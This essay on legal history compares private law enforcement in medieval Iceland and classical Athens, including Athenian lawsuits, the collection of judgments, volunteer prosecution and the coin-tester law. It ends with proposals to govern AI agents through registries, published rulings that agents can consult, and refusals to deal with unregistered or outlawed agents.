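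New law books in 1271 and 1281 abolished the office of chieftain and brought in royal officials. Sigurðsson says the submission brought peace and later quarrels within the elite were minor compared with the battles of 1220–60. The new officials objected to private arbitration because it deprived them of their share of the fines, and by about 1300 it had almost disappeared. Leading Icelanders now got their power from the king and no longer needed farmers' support, so they had less reason to protect farmers.

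### Why power became concentrated

One possible cause is the tithe, a church tax introduced around 1097. A quarter went to the poor, a quarter to the bishop, and half to the local church and its priest. Churches often belonged to the families that had founded them. According to *Fjorns Notes on Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (Fjorn, 2025), a reader's summary of Miller's book, the ability to profit from tithes became a major influence on economic position in the twelfth century. Gogłoza adds that richer people paid a lower rate.

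Suppose a district paid tithes worth 40 cows a year. Half would go to the church and its priest, and a chieftain who owned the church could benefit from what was left after expenses. He could use this income to buy another chieftaincy or reward armed men, even if some of his followers had left.

On this explanation, private enforcement might have lasted if the tithe had not made some chieftains less dependent on their followers. The great families rose in the century after the tithe began, which fits. But the chieftains themselves made the country's laws, so the tithe did not simply come from outside the system.

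Another explanation is that chieftaincies were property, so one owner could collect several. This would be a fault in the design, because the system relied on competition between chieftains but let them buy each other out. However, people had been selling chieftaincies well before the great families took over, so this does not explain why the process took so long. The tithe may have provided the money to buy them, in which case both explanations are partly right.

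If the Norwegian king was the main cause of the Commonwealth's end, Iceland's legal system may have worked well enough internally but been unable to resist a stronger neighbour. The king certainly decided how the Commonwealth ended, but only about seven chieftains were left when he became heavily involved. A century earlier he would have had to win over many more, and they would have had less need of an outside ally.

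The remaining explanation is that leading chieftains gained control of whole districts. Farmers could then no longer easily choose another protector, and the chieftain became more like a local ruler. This suggests that competition between private protectors can end in local monopolies, which then fight one another as small states do. But power was also becoming more concentrated elsewhere in medieval Europe, including in countries with kings, so private enforcement cannot be the only reason this happened in Iceland.

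The king's involvement therefore explains how the Commonwealth ended better than it explains why the Commonwealth had become so vulnerable. Private enforcement needed many chieftains of roughly equal strength, and Icelandic law had no effective way to keep them equal. This serious design weakness took roughly three centuries to become fatal. It is harder to know whether an ordinary farmer in 1240 was less likely to recover a debt than his great-grandfather had been, because the sagas of that period are mostly about the great families.

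## From verdict to payment in classical Athens

An Athenian who won a private lawsuit had to collect the money himself, as an Icelander did, but he had no chieftain to ask for help. He relied on friends, relatives and further lawsuits. A loser who resisted long enough could end up owing money to the city as well, and any citizen could then act against him.

In *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015), the political scientist Federica Carugati joined Hadfield and Weingast to apply their model of collective punishment to this system. The paper's example of a private suit, a buyer deceived about a slave's debts, comes from a real case of about 326 BC. According to *Case XII*, a modern commentary, the buyer's speech survives, with gaps, on a papyrus from Egypt.

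### The perfume seller's debts

The buyer was a farmer named Epicrates, who had fallen in love with a slave boy. He tells the story in *Against Athenogenes* (1954 translation), a speech Hypereides wrote for him to deliver in court. Athenogenes, an Egyptian living in Athens, owned the boy, his brother and their father, Midas, who ran a perfume shop. Epicrates agreed to pay 4,000 drachmas for the freedom of all three. Athenogenes then suggested that Epicrates formally buy them instead and then free them himself, which would earn him their gratitude.

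The sale also made Epicrates responsible for Midas's debts. The contract named a few small ones and mentioned in passing any debt that Midas might owe to anyone else. Within three months, the debts had reached about five talents, or 30,000 drachmas. *On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise* (Fleck and Hanssen 2011) puts one talent at ten to twenty years' income for a skilled worker.

When Epicrates and his friends confronted Athenogenes in the market, a crowd gathered. People abused Athenogenes and urged Epicrates to arrest him as a kidnapper. Epicrates summoned him to court instead, which was probably wise, since the crowd's anger could not release Epicrates from the contract.

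The verdict is unknown, and the law did not clearly favour either man. Athenogenes could say that the law made agreements binding. Epicrates replied that this applied only to just agreements, and he cited other laws by analogy. One prohibited lying in the market, and another let a buyer return a slave whose seller had hidden a physical disability. He also cited a law of Solon's that made whoever owned a slave at the time of an offence responsible for it, but unpaid debts are not obviously offences.

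### Summons, speeches and vote

The person bringing a private suit had to deliver the summons himself. Most such suits went first to the Forty, a board of officials chosen by lot. According to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*, they decided claims of up to ten drachmas and passed larger ones to public arbitrators. An arbitrator tried to get the two sides to agree and gave a decision if they would not. Either side could then take the case to a jury. In a dispute over more than 1,000 drachmas, each side paid a court fee of 30 drachmas, and the loser refunded the winner's fee.

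Jurors were male citizens over thirty who had volunteered and sworn an oath at the start of the year. On the morning of a trial, they dropped their name tickets into chests, which Aristotle says a servant shook before the draw, so nobody could know in advance which jurors to bribe. Most courts had 500 members, and the city combined two or three courts for important public cases.

No judge explained the law. Each side found the laws that helped it and had a clerk read them aloud. Litigants had to speak for themselves, though they could memorise a speech someone else had written. The trial ended within a day, and the jurors voted without discussing the case.

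Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. Aristotle says that jurors covered the stems with their hands so that the litigants could not tell them apart. Each juror put the ballot he wanted to count into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. According to Aristotle, attendants then set out the counted ballots on a board with holes, and a crier announced the number for each side. A tie went to the defendant. If necessary, the jurors voted again on the damages.

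Everyone in court therefore learned the size of the majority, and a litigant who lost by 400 votes to 100 could see that he had few sympathisers. But nobody learned how any particular juror had voted, whereas a buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's model joins a boycott openly.

### Collecting the judgment

Suppose the jurors awarded damages to Epicrates. If Athenogenes did not pay by the deadline, Epicrates could go to Athenogenes' shop with some friends and take goods to cover the debt.

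*Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, a speech from the 350s BC that Perseus publishes in translation, describes a visit of this kind. The speaker, a rich man in command of a warship, owed Theophemus money under a court judgment. He says Theophemus had given him more time to pay. Theophemus nevertheless seized fifty of his sheep, along with their shepherd, and went on to the speaker's farm with a brother and a brother-in-law. They broke open a gate and carried off the furniture. The speaker's wife told them that the sheep and slaves were already worth more than the judgment, and that the money was waiting at the bank. When the speaker's old nurse tried to save a cup, they beat her until she let go of it.

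The neighbours' slaves shouted from the rooftops to people in the street. One passer-by, Hagnophilus, came to see what was happening. According to the speech, he watched from a neighbour's land because he thought it wrong to enter the house while its owner was away.

The speaker paid Theophemus at the bank the next day, in front of witnesses. The speech lists 1,100 drachmas for the judgment, a penalty of one sixth of that sum, and 30 drachmas for court fees, for a total of 1,313 drachmas and 2 obols. Theophemus then refused to return the sheep, slaves and furniture unless the speaker dropped all claims against him and his associates.

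Theophemus may well have said that the deadline had passed. The speaker complains about the timing, the violence and the presence of two men to whom he owed nothing, but not about a creditor coming in person to collect. Such visits had some legal limits. A law discussed by the classicist Scafuro prohibited violence against debtors during festivals, even if they owed money under a judgment.

If a debtor drove the creditor away, the creditor could bring a suit for ejectment (*dike exoules*). If he won, the court confirmed his right to take the property by force, and the debtor had to pay the city a fine equal to the debt, on top of the debt itself. Demosthenes, in *Against Meidias* (1935 translation), explained that the lawmaker treated every act of violence as an offence against the whole community, because "force belongs to the few, but the laws to all alike".

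### Debtors to the city

An unpaid private debt did not affect a man's standing as a citizen, but he lost his civic rights if he failed to pay a public debt. According to *Penalties in Action in Classical Athens* (Kucharski, 2014), this penalty, called *atimia*, barred him from attending the Assembly, holding office, sitting on a jury, prosecuting, testifying, and entering the sanctuaries or the Agora, the main public square and market. He regained his rights when he paid, but if he died first, his descendants inherited both the debt and the *atimia*.

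Most fines doubled if they were still unpaid by the ninth of the ten periods in the Council's year, so the 1,000-drachma fine could become 2,000. Historians aren't sure whether the debtor lost his rights as soon as the city imposed the fine or only at that deadline.

Other citizens could enforce these restrictions. A debtor who ignored them risked arrest or denunciation, and if he held office or entered a sanctuary, the penalty was death. A citizen could also list the debtor's property for the city to confiscate and sell, a procedure called *apographe*. The debtor could not use the resulting trial to dispute the debt, but someone else could claim to own the listed property.

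A citizen who won such a case received three quarters of the proceeds, according to the manuscripts of one speech. If a farm sold for 2,000 drachmas, he would receive 1,500 and the treasury 500. The historian Stephen Todd has suggested that the text should read "a third", which would bring the reward closer to that for some other prosecutions but still give citizens a good reason to look into strangers' debts.

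The ejectment suit could therefore allow any citizen to intervene in a private quarrel. But the threat was weaker against Athenogenes, who as a foreigner had no seat in the Assembly to lose. Epicrates would have had to rely more on seizing goods from Athenogenes's three perfume stalls.

A rich citizen could also delay enforcement of a judgment against him. Demosthenes won a slander suit against his enemy Meidias, who did not appear. When Meidias missed the deadline for payment, Demosthenes says he could have seized property but chose to sue for ejectment. Meidias kept delaying that suit. The delay lasted eight years according to a witness statement in the manuscripts, though the statement may be a later invention. Meidias also got the arbitrator who had ruled against him, a man of modest means named Strato, removed from the list of arbitrators and stripped of his civic rights.

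Demosthenes adds that Meidias had still paid nothing. Demosthenes wanted to anger the jurors and probably exaggerated. But if the outline of his account is right, the arbitrator lost his citizen rights (atimia), while Meidias kept his because the ejectment suit never reached a jury.

### Prosecution by "anyone who wishes"

Only the injured party could bring a private suit. For wrongs against the community, the law generally let "anyone who wishes" among the citizens prosecute. Fleck and Hanssen argue that Athens depended on these volunteers because officials, chosen by lot for a single year, had little reason to prosecute.

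Some public suits, such as apographe, offered a reward, but many did not. People also prosecuted to hurt an enemy or advance a political career. Harris (1999), in *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law*, points out that prosecutors who admitted to a quarrel with the defendant took care to say that they were also serving the public.

A prosecutor who abandoned a public case or won less than a fifth of the votes was fined 1,000 drachmas, about two or three years' income for a skilled worker. In a court of 500, he needed at least 100 votes to avoid the fine. Suppose a citizen lists a farm worth 2,000 drachmas, with an even chance of winning and one chance in ten of winning less than a fifth of the votes. On average, he gains 750 drachmas in rewards and loses 100 in fines. In a suit with no reward, he can expect only the loss, so he needs some other motive to prosecute.

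The prosecutor also lost the right to bring public suits. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen thought that the prosecutor lost only the right to bring the same type of case again, and that people often ignored even this penalty. Hansen counted at least fifteen prosecutors who dropped public cases without punishment, and four whom the city punished. Harris replies that several of the fifteen never dropped a formal charge. One was an official who settled privately with Polyzelus, the man who had struck him, before bringing any case. Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, supports Harris by listing several kinds of public suit that a failed prosecutor could no longer bring. But Harris has to assume that some speakers lied about how badly their opponents had lost earlier cases.

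Athenians often complained about *sykophantai*, people who prosecuted maliciously or for money. In a case Harris discusses, Andocides and Callias were competing for the right to marry an heiress into their families. Andocides said that Callias paid a man named Cephisius 1,000 drachmas to bring a charge against him, and later offered to arrange a settlement. Andocides was defending himself on that charge, so he had a motive to blame a plot, but he evidently expected jurors to believe that someone would pay for a prosecution.

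The fine gave people a reason not to bring hopeless cases, but it did not stop anyone from demanding money before filing a charge. Such extortion was a likely result of giving every citizen the power to prosecute.

### The coin tester

An Athenian law of 375/4 BC had one person decide which silver coins were good and relied on private people to report sellers who ignored his decisions. Excavators found the law in 1970, inscribed on a marble slab built into the wall of a drain in the Agora, and Stroud (1974) first published the text in *An Athenian Law on Silver Coinage*. Giovannini (1975), in *Athenian Currency in the Late Fifth and Early Fourth Century B.C.*, connects the law to an emergency in which Athenians had stopped trusting their own coins and sometimes refused to accept them.

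Attic Inscriptions Online's translation of the *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC*, describes how coins were tested. A public tester sat among the bankers' tables every day, or in the Council chamber when the city was receiving payments. If a coin had a bronze or lead core, he cut it through and it became the property of the Mother of the Gods. Sellers had to accept any coin he approved. A seller who refused lost everything he was offering for sale that day.

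Anyone reporting a seller in the grain market for refusing a good coin went to the officials in charge there. Other officials took reports from the rest of the city and from the port of Piraeus. All these officials decided cases worth up to ten drachmas themselves and sent larger ones to a jury. A successful informer received half the value of the seller's goods. If a fishmonger with 40 drachmas' worth of fish refused a good coin, the customer could report him and, if the jury convicted him, receive 20 drachmas.

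The law also set penalties for the people who ran the system. The tester for Piraeus was to be a slave owned by the city, and a tester who neglected his work received fifty lashes. Any qualified Athenian could report an official who failed to carry out the law. If the Council convicted the official, he lost his post and could be fined up to 500 drachmas.

The tester had to return foreign coins to their owner if they copied the Athenian design but contained good silver. The stone is damaged at this point, and historians disagree about whether sellers then had to accept these coins, which affects how much the tester could settle. Ellithorpe (2019) notes in *Athenian Mercantilism* that scholars still debate how to reconstruct the text.

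The tester was almost the simplest possible classification institution. A customer and a fishmonger who disagreed about a coin could take it to the same table and get an answer. But customers had different reasons for reporting a seller than in Hadfield and Weingast's model, because the law paid them immediately. It is unclear how well the law worked, because the stone records the rules but not how often people used them.

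### Reforms from Draco to the revised laws

In an OUPblog summary of their work, Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast argue that Athens stayed orderly and prosperous for most of the period from 508 to 322 BC, without public prosecutors, expert judges or an organised police force, because ordinary citizens took part in making the laws, judging cases and carrying out penalties. This spread common knowledge of what counted as a wrong. Citizens also had a reason to enforce rules that protected everyone whose help was needed to enforce them.

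They trace this system through a series of reforms and emphasise that new rules stayed close to existing customs until people had accepted them. Draco's homicide law, traditionally dated to about 621 BC, left prosecution to the victim's relatives but distinguished deliberate from unintentional killing. An unintentional killer went into exile, and the victim's family could pardon him. If he returned without a pardon, a private person could lawfully kill him.

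Solon's reforms of 594 BC ended the enslavement of citizens for debt. Later Athenians also credited him with letting anyone prosecute on a victim's behalf and letting litigants appeal to a popular court. Enforcement no longer depended only on having relatives willing to sue.

Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 and again in 404 BC. The Athenians revised their laws during these years and finished after restoring democracy in 403. They displayed the laws in public and ruled that a decree of the Assembly could not override them. New laws now had to go through lawmakers called *nomothetai*, and anyone could prosecute a person who proposed a law without following the rules. Fleck and Hanssen (2019), in *Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens*, describe a trade-off. People can rely more on laws that are hard to change, but such laws make it harder for the city to respond to new circumstances.

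Some of the evidence for these lawmaking rules is weak. The 2015 article cites several documents in one of Demosthenes's speeches that a lecture handout from BLOD, a Greek online lecture archive, calls forgeries. The coin law is better evidence because it opens with a statement that the lawmakers had approved it. Historians still disagree about whether these lawmakers were a separate panel or a special meeting of the Assembly.

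The reforms fit the theory reasonably well, but they also had more immediate causes, including debt, blood feuds and civil war. The laws could have helped create common knowledge even if the reformers were not thinking about it.

### What a large jury could make known

According to the 2015 account, a citizen who heard of a verdict knew that several hundred men much like himself had reached it, so he could expect other citizens to support the winner. He also had a reason to help, because he might one day need the same support.

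The size of the jury makes the first step plausible. Suppose 60 percent of citizens would side with the plaintiff after hearing both speeches. If jurors vote independently, a random jury of 500 would almost always find for him, while a jury of twelve would give him a majority only about two times in three. An Athenian who knew what people generally thought could therefore often predict a verdict, even though the jurors gave no reasons. But if only 52 percent favoured the plaintiff, the large jury would find for him about four times in five. Where opinion was that evenly divided, as it may have been over Epicrates's contract, a verdict was a much less reliable guide to the next case.

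Juries were also not perfectly representative. By the late fourth century, jury pay was only about a quarter of a skilled worker's wage, so people with well-paid work may have stayed away.

It is harder to show that individual verdicts were common knowledge. A jury of 500 was less than 2 percent of roughly 30,000 citizens, and everyone else had to hear the result from jurors and spectators. Regular jury service probably taught many citizens what their neighbours would punish, but fewer would have known that a particular farmer had lost a suit. Fleck and Hanssen also explain the large amateur juries differently, as a way to keep legal experts from using their knowledge for their own benefit. The daily lottery and hidden ballots fit this explanation at least as well, since both made it harder to influence jurors.

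The speeches give even less support to the idea that strangers helped collect private judgments to preserve the system. Theophemus brought his brother and brother-in-law. Hagnophilus, who had no stake in the debt, watched from next door and could later say what he had seen. The crowd around Athenogenes was ready to call for an arrest, but Epicrates does not say anyone offered to help him make one.

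## How much enforcement in Athens was private

Theophemus seized his debtor's sheep without help from any official, but Aristotle's account of the Athenian constitution lists about 700 officials, as Adam points out in *Réponse à Edward Harris*. Some could fine, whip, arrest or execute people. Historians disagree about how much enforcement these officials left to private citizens.

### Officials who could use force

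A board called the Eleven ran the prison and carried out executions. A citizen who caught a thief in the act could drag him to the Eleven, who put him to death at once if he confessed. Adam quotes the historian Louis Gernet, who called this procedure private in its author but public in its effect. When some citizens fell behind with a property tax, the Assembly voted to have the Eleven help a politician named Androtion collect it by force.

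Officials often took public slaves with them. The best known of these slaves are the Scythian archers. In one of Aristophanes's comedies, a herald orders the archers to arrest a man for disrupting the Assembly. In another, an archer ties a prisoner to a plank and guards him with a whip. These scenes are fictional, but the jokes would not have worked if the audience had never seen archers arrest anyone.

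Smaller boards dealt with everyday matters. Harris's *Who Enforced the Law in Classical Athens?* describes ten market supervisors, who used whips to keep banned people out of the market. Ten city supervisors enforced building rules, stopped people from dumping dung close to the city, and capped a flute player's fee at two drachmas. Eventually 35 grain wardens checked that bread prices stayed in line with the price of grain. Other officials watched over the port, and Joyce's *Lawless Populism or Legal Principle?* (2020) adds that collectors of a harbour duty could fine people who evaded it.

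A man who didn't pay a fine became a public debtor and lost his civic rights. Harris cites Pyrrhus, who sat as a juror while he owed the city money. Someone denounced him to an official, and a court sentenced him to death.

Losing civic rights meant little to a foreign trader, and he could sail away, so Athens used prison in merchants' lawsuits. *Against Apaturius*, a speech preserved among those of Demosthenes, mentions a law that kept the loser in prison until he paid.

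### Citizens or officials

In *Policing Athens*, a 1994 study of courtroom speeches, Hunter argued that citizens did most of the investigating, arresting and prosecuting, and often settled quarrels without any official. Hunter included gossip and family pressure among the ways Athenians kept order. The political theorist Moshe Berent went further and called the Greek city a stateless society.

Harris replies that Athenian laws and decrees usually assigned enforcement to officials. Under a decree of 320 BC, for example, the market supervisors could force anyone who dumped rubbish in certain streets to clear it up. Slaves who broke the rules received fifty lashes. The decree gave private prosecutors no role.

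Another decree, from 352/1 BC, named the officials responsible for some sacred land and then added "any other Athenian who wishes". Harris estimates that the list covered more than 800 officials and concludes that volunteers were a last resort. But about 500 of these officials were members of the Council and roughly 200 belonged to the Areopagus, a council of former senior officials, so few of these men can have spent much time guarding the land.

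Harris also shows that the law restricted private force. A citizen could arrest only a few kinds of offender, such as thieves, and only when their guilt was obvious. A man who wanted to search a neighbour's house for stolen goods had to go in naked, apparently so that he could not plant anything. In the late 340s, Demosthenes found a man named Antiphon in hiding and accused him of spying for Macedon. The Assembly released Antiphon because Demosthenes had entered a private house without a decree. The Areopagus then investigated the charge and arrested Antiphon, and the city tortured and executed him.

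Hunter and Harris disagree partly because they prefer different evidence. Hunter relies on speeches about private quarrels, in which private people naturally take most of the actions described. Harris relies heavily on laws and decrees, which, like the charters of the Champagne fairs, record what officials were supposed to do.

### Three speeches, read two ways

Hunter and Harris also interpret some of the same speeches differently. In Lysias's *Against Simon*, the speaker and Simon are rivals for a boy named Theodotus. Simon breaks into the speaker's house, hits him and throws stones at him, and the speaker goes abroad instead of suing. Later, Simon and his friends drag Theodotus out of a shop and beat him. The speaker tries to rescue him, and everyone in the fight suffers head injuries.

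Hunter cites this story as a case of Athenians dealing with violence without the authorities. Harris answers that nobody in it enforces any law, since the brawl ends only when both sides stop throwing punches. He is right about that, but the story also gives little support to his own view, because no official appears on either occasion.

In *Against Pancleon*, also by Lysias, Nicomedes seizes Pancleon and claims him as his slave. Hunter treats this as an arrest by a private citizen. Harris objects that Nicomedes was recovering property, much as a farmer would lead back a stray animal. Harris says the same of Phrynion, who took Neaera from the house of her partner, Stephanus, and claimed to own her. Stephanus asserted that she was free. Harris is right that these men were not arresting criminals, but taking back what one claims to own is still self-help, and here the claim was disputed.

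The third speech is *Against Evergus and Mnesibulus*, which also describes the raid on the sheep. Before that raid, the speaker had gone to Theophemus's house to recover ship's equipment that belonged to the city. Hunter calls this self-help, but Harris argues much more convincingly that the speaker was acting as an official. He commanded a warship, which made him an official, and he was acting under a law and a decree of the Council. He also brought a public slave with him.

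But when Theophemus later came to collect his own judgment, he brought his brother and brother-in-law. The same quarrel included public enforcement of a debt to the city and private enforcement of a debt to a citizen. Harris acknowledges in his last note that he did not discuss how people collected private judgments. He suggests that local officials may have helped, but he bases this on a line in a comedy, which is weak evidence for a regular practice. In Aristophanes's *Clouds*, a debtor implies that one of these officials will come after him for money he owes to private lenders.

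The division of labour was probably similar elsewhere. Officials had most of the power to use force in markets and streets and over public money, while citizens supplied much of the information and brought most prosecutions. Under the coin law, a customer reported the fishmonger and officials took the fish. Harris compares such reports to the tips that modern police receive, though an Athenian volunteer often had to argue the case in court as well. Adam largely agrees with Harris and notes that officials sometimes acted as prosecutors, but she accepts that volunteers brought most public cases.

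Even lawful private force could be risky. According to a hostile speech against Neaera, Stephanus caught a man named Epaenetus with her daughter and held him until he promised to pay 3,000 drachmas. Once free, Epaenetus charged him with wrongful imprisonment. Stephanus was afraid of what a trial might reveal, so he settled for 1,000 drachmas from Epaenetus towards the daughter's dowry. Harris uses the case to show that the law protected people from abuses of self-help, but it protected Epaenetus only after he had been locked up, and he still had to pay.

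### What the courts enforced

Historians also disagree about what jurors were doing when they voted. David Cohen argued in a 1995 book that Athenians used the courts mainly to pursue feuds and compete for honour. He cites Aristotle, who wrote that taking revenge on enemies is more honourable than coming to terms with them.

Joyce replies that Aristotle was describing how people feel, not recommending revenge. He also cites Lysias's prosecution of Eratosthenes, one of the oligarchs who had seized power in 404 BC. Lysias blamed Eratosthenes for his brother's death but told the jurors that his private grievance was not the issue. But Joyce accepts that politicians misused the courts against their rivals in the last decades of the fifth century.

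Lysias's denial is weak evidence of his real motives, but it suggests what he thought jurors wanted to hear. Cohen's theory is therefore more convincing about why people sued than about how juries decided. Demosthenes's claim that violence wrongs the whole community needs similar caution. Cohen thinks this idea was central to Athenian views of crime, but Gagarin argues in *Public Crimes and Private Crimes in Athenian Law* that it was a standard theme of courtroom speeches.

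Gabriel Herman saw much less feuding. He thought that the city's small size and a shared code of self-restraint encouraged people to obey the law, according to *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens*, an article by the legal historian Adriaan Lanni reposted on Brewminate. Two court speeches are consistent with his view. The speaker in *Against Simon* says he left the country rather than fight back, and Ariston, a soldier in one of Demosthenes's speeches, says he reported drunken bullies to his general instead of hitting them. However, both men wanted to impress a jury and may have behaved worse than they said.

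In *Law and Order in Ancient Athens* (2016), Lanni thinks the city was too large and diverse for everyone to know one another. In an earlier article, *Social Norms in the Ancient Athenian Courts* (2009), she argued that the courts helped keep order by punishing behaviour that no statute covered, as well as old offences that nobody had prosecuted. Litigants therefore had good reason to search an opponent's past for wrongdoing.

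Suppose a man mistreats his elderly father and has only a 5 percent chance of being prosecuted for it. If he also has a 40 percent chance of being in court one day over something else, and his opponent would be sure to bring up the mistreatment, the chance that a jury hears about it rises to 43 percent. This gives him more reason to behave well, even without a public prosecutor. But he might also lose a boundary dispute because of this, even if he was in the right. The threat is also weak against anyone who expects to stay out of court.

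Harris argues in *The Rule of Law in Action in Democratic Athens* (2013) that juries applied the statutes rather than deciding each case as they pleased. Jurors swore to vote according to the laws and to judge only the charge in the written complaint, and speakers often cited earlier verdicts. The oath is good evidence of what Athenians expected of jurors but weaker evidence of what jurors did, since experienced speechwriters kept including material about character and presumably thought it worked.

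The two views may suit different kinds of case. Harvard Law School's *Tracing the rule of law to classical Athens* reports that Lanni found courts applied the law more strictly in homicide and maritime cases and judged more flexibly in others. A merchant deciding whether to lend money on a cargo needed to know how a court would treat the contract.

This dispute affects how well Athens fits Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which people support an institution only if they can predict its rulings. If Athenian juries followed statutes and earlier verdicts, their rulings would have been fairly predictable. Widely shared norms could also have made rulings predictable, but a litigant could not know which episode from his past an opponent would bring up. If verdicts mostly reflected the progress of a feud, other citizens could have learned very little from them about what the next jury would punish.

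### Harris's review of Carugati

Carugati, who wrote the 2015 paper on Athens with Hadfield and Weingast, developed her account of Athenian institutions in a 2019 book, *Creating a Constitution*. Harris (2022) reviewed the book harshly in *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens*. He says that she relied uncritically on Hunter and therefore overlooked most of the officials who regulated trade. He finds no market officials except the coin testers in her discussion of the economy.

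Harris also objects to how Carugati studied the courts. She adapted a method for analysing modern voters and applied it to an invented lawsuit over a proposal to grant land to resident foreigners. Harris replies that Athens already made such grants to individuals by decree, so the case could never have arisen. He asks why she didn't analyse one of the surviving speeches instead. An invented case can still illustrate how a model works, but it is not evidence that Athenian jurors behaved as the model predicts.

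Carugati and Harris agree on more than the tone of the review suggests. Both reject the idea that juries made up the law as they went along, and both think that ordinary citizens as well as the rich went to court. Carugati argues that jurors followed the statutes, interpreting them partly as they thought an average citizen would. Harris asks how jurors could have known this, and answers that litigants pointed to earlier decisions. If he is right, that would lend some support to Carugati's broader theory, because earlier decisions would have helped citizens predict verdicts.

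His point about officials is a stronger objection to the 2015 theory. If market supervisors could fine dishonest traders themselves, honest trading is not evidence that citizens coordinated to punish cheats. The theory is more plausible for prosecutions by volunteers and for private judgments, where officials did less.

### How orderly Athens was

Lanni calls Athens remarkably peaceful by ancient and modern standards, and much of this debate is about how to explain that peace. But no crime figures survive, so nobody can calculate a murder rate for Athens. Nobody can say what share of losing defendants paid, either.

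Only about one court speech survives for each year, which is too few to show how much enforcement was private. The speeches exaggerate disorder because people only needed one if they had a quarrel. But they may also understate it, because speakers played down their own violence and many victims never sued.

Laws are no easier to use as evidence of how common crime was. Athens had a special legal category for thieves who stole the clothes off people's backs, and around 445 BC it posted three archers to guard against runaway slaves and these thieves. The thieves must have been common enough to worry people, but we can't tell from the laws how common they were. Joyce lists the city's many officials and infers that Athenians could live without fear. That inference is weak because a city might appoint more officials in response to more crime.

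The evidence for political stability is better. After the civil war ended in 403 BC, the democracy lasted for about eighty years, and trade revived. A city in constant violent disorder would probably not have managed this. But a city can have a stable government and a busy port and still have a good deal of assault and theft, and many unpaid debts. Stability and trade also do not help to choose between the theories, because self-restraint, active officials and well-informed juries could each have produced them.

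### Who could not take part

Citizen men were a minority of the people who lived under Athenian law. Women could not bring lawsuits themselves and depended on a husband or another male relative, so a woman whose husband mistreated her might need his help to take him to court. A senior official called the eponymous archon looked after orphans, heiresses and pregnant widows, and could fine people who wronged them. Inside the home, as Lanni argues in *Public and Private in Classical Athenian Law Enforcement*, the head of the household had almost sole power to discipline its members.

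Slaves had far less protection. Litigants could use evidence obtained by torturing a slave, and slaves received lashes for offences that carried a fine for free people. Yet public slaves did much of the city's physical enforcement. They included the archers, who arrested citizens but could not vote on the laws they enforced.

The law protected resident foreigners from enslavement, and Harris notes, against Carugati, that they could use the courts as early as the fifth century. But they could not sit on juries or vote in the Assembly, and the right to prosecute as "anyone who wishes" generally belonged to citizens.

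This inequality is consistent with Hadfield and Weingast's theory, in which an institution has to protect only the people whose help it needs to punish offenders. Athens did not need women or slaves to vote or prosecute, but it needed foreign merchants to bring it grain, which may be why it gave the merchants quick trials and a way to imprison debtors.

The claim that ordinary people enforced the law because it served them is therefore about adult male citizens and, to some extent, foreign traders. Most other people in Athens had little say in what counted as a wrong. If they obeyed, fear of a master or husband could explain it just as well as any benefit they got from the law.

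## Proposals to govern AI agents by similar means

Several researchers propose governing AI agents with registers, public rulings and refusals to deal. An AI agent is a software system that takes actions and makes deals on someone's behalf with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites the 1990 law merchant paper as evidence that private record-keeping helped trade to grow before modern regulation. The Champagne records do not support that reading, so the proposals have to rest more on the theory than on the history of the fairs. *An Economy of AI Agents* also cites Athens, where a man had to be on his village's register of citizens before he could own land. It says he also had to be registered to enforce a contract in court, but that claim is too strong, since resident foreigners could use the courts as well.

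### Registration and refusal to deal

Gillian Hadfield, who built the boycott model with Weingast, has written about registering AI agents for several years. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield 2024) raised the problem in Fortune magazine, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) proposes a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

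Hadfield and Koh compare AI agents to companies. A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and few people want a contract with a partner they cannot sue. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a supplier would have a selfish reason to turn away an unregistered one. It would lose a sale but avoid a customer it could not take to court. Nobody would have to make a sacrifice for the community, unlike in Hadfield and Weingast's model, where the buyers do.

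Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed scheme, which workshop participants designed that August. An AI agent's owner registers it with an independent registry and receives an identifier that works like a car's number plate. A trading partner who sees the identifier knows that some legal person is responsible for the agent, but not who that person is. The registry can trace the owner if something goes wrong.

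Trading partners would choose how much to check. A shop selling paper clips might ignore the identifier, while a bank could ask who owns the AI agent and how much it may spend. Some activities, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, could require identification. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start the scheme without new legislation or a new government body.

### Rulings that software can look up

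Registration identifies an AI agent but does not settle whether it has done anything wrong. Hadfield and several co-authors have therefore called for classification institutions that AI agents can consult while making a decision. A citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a similar body would write general standards and publish worked examples. An AI agent facing an unclear case could send a question over the internet and get an answer before acting. Hard cases could go to a human jury, or to software that predicts such a jury's verdict and that people regularly check against real verdicts.

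For example, a retailers' association might adopt a rule barring its members' AI agents from choosing suppliers under political pressure. If a local politician asked a shop's agent to drop a supplier who had opposed the politician's re-election, the agent could look up the rule and ignore the request.

The closest historical counterpart to an institution that answers AI agents' questions is probably the Athenian coin tester, who gave buyer and seller the same answer at the same table. A private answer to one AI agent would be less useful, because the others would not know about it. The institution would have to publish its answers, or at least give the same answer to everyone who asks, for traders to coordinate on them.

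Hadfield and colleagues also want AI agents to help punish wrongdoing, for instance by refusing to buy from a firm that ignores court orders. Otherwise, dishonest firms would have less to fear as software replaced human customers who might have stayed away. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents would do this.

### Iceland and digital outlaws

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses medieval Iceland to argue that law does not need central enforcement. It describes the law-speaker, the victim's private right to prosecute, and the sale of claims to people better able to collect. It adds that such sales could lead to efficient deterrence, because hired enforcers could publish lists of their customers to warn off criminals.

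In the sagas, the stronger party nearly always dictated the terms, though in theory the system might work as described. The 2024 paper also relies on Hadfield and Weingast for its account of Iceland, so it does not independently support their theory.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies outlawry to AI agents. A registrar would revoke an offending AI agent's registration, and other agents would have to refuse it service or risk punishment themselves. The offender would also lose access to the most desirable AI models, and the rules could let others seize its assets without liability.

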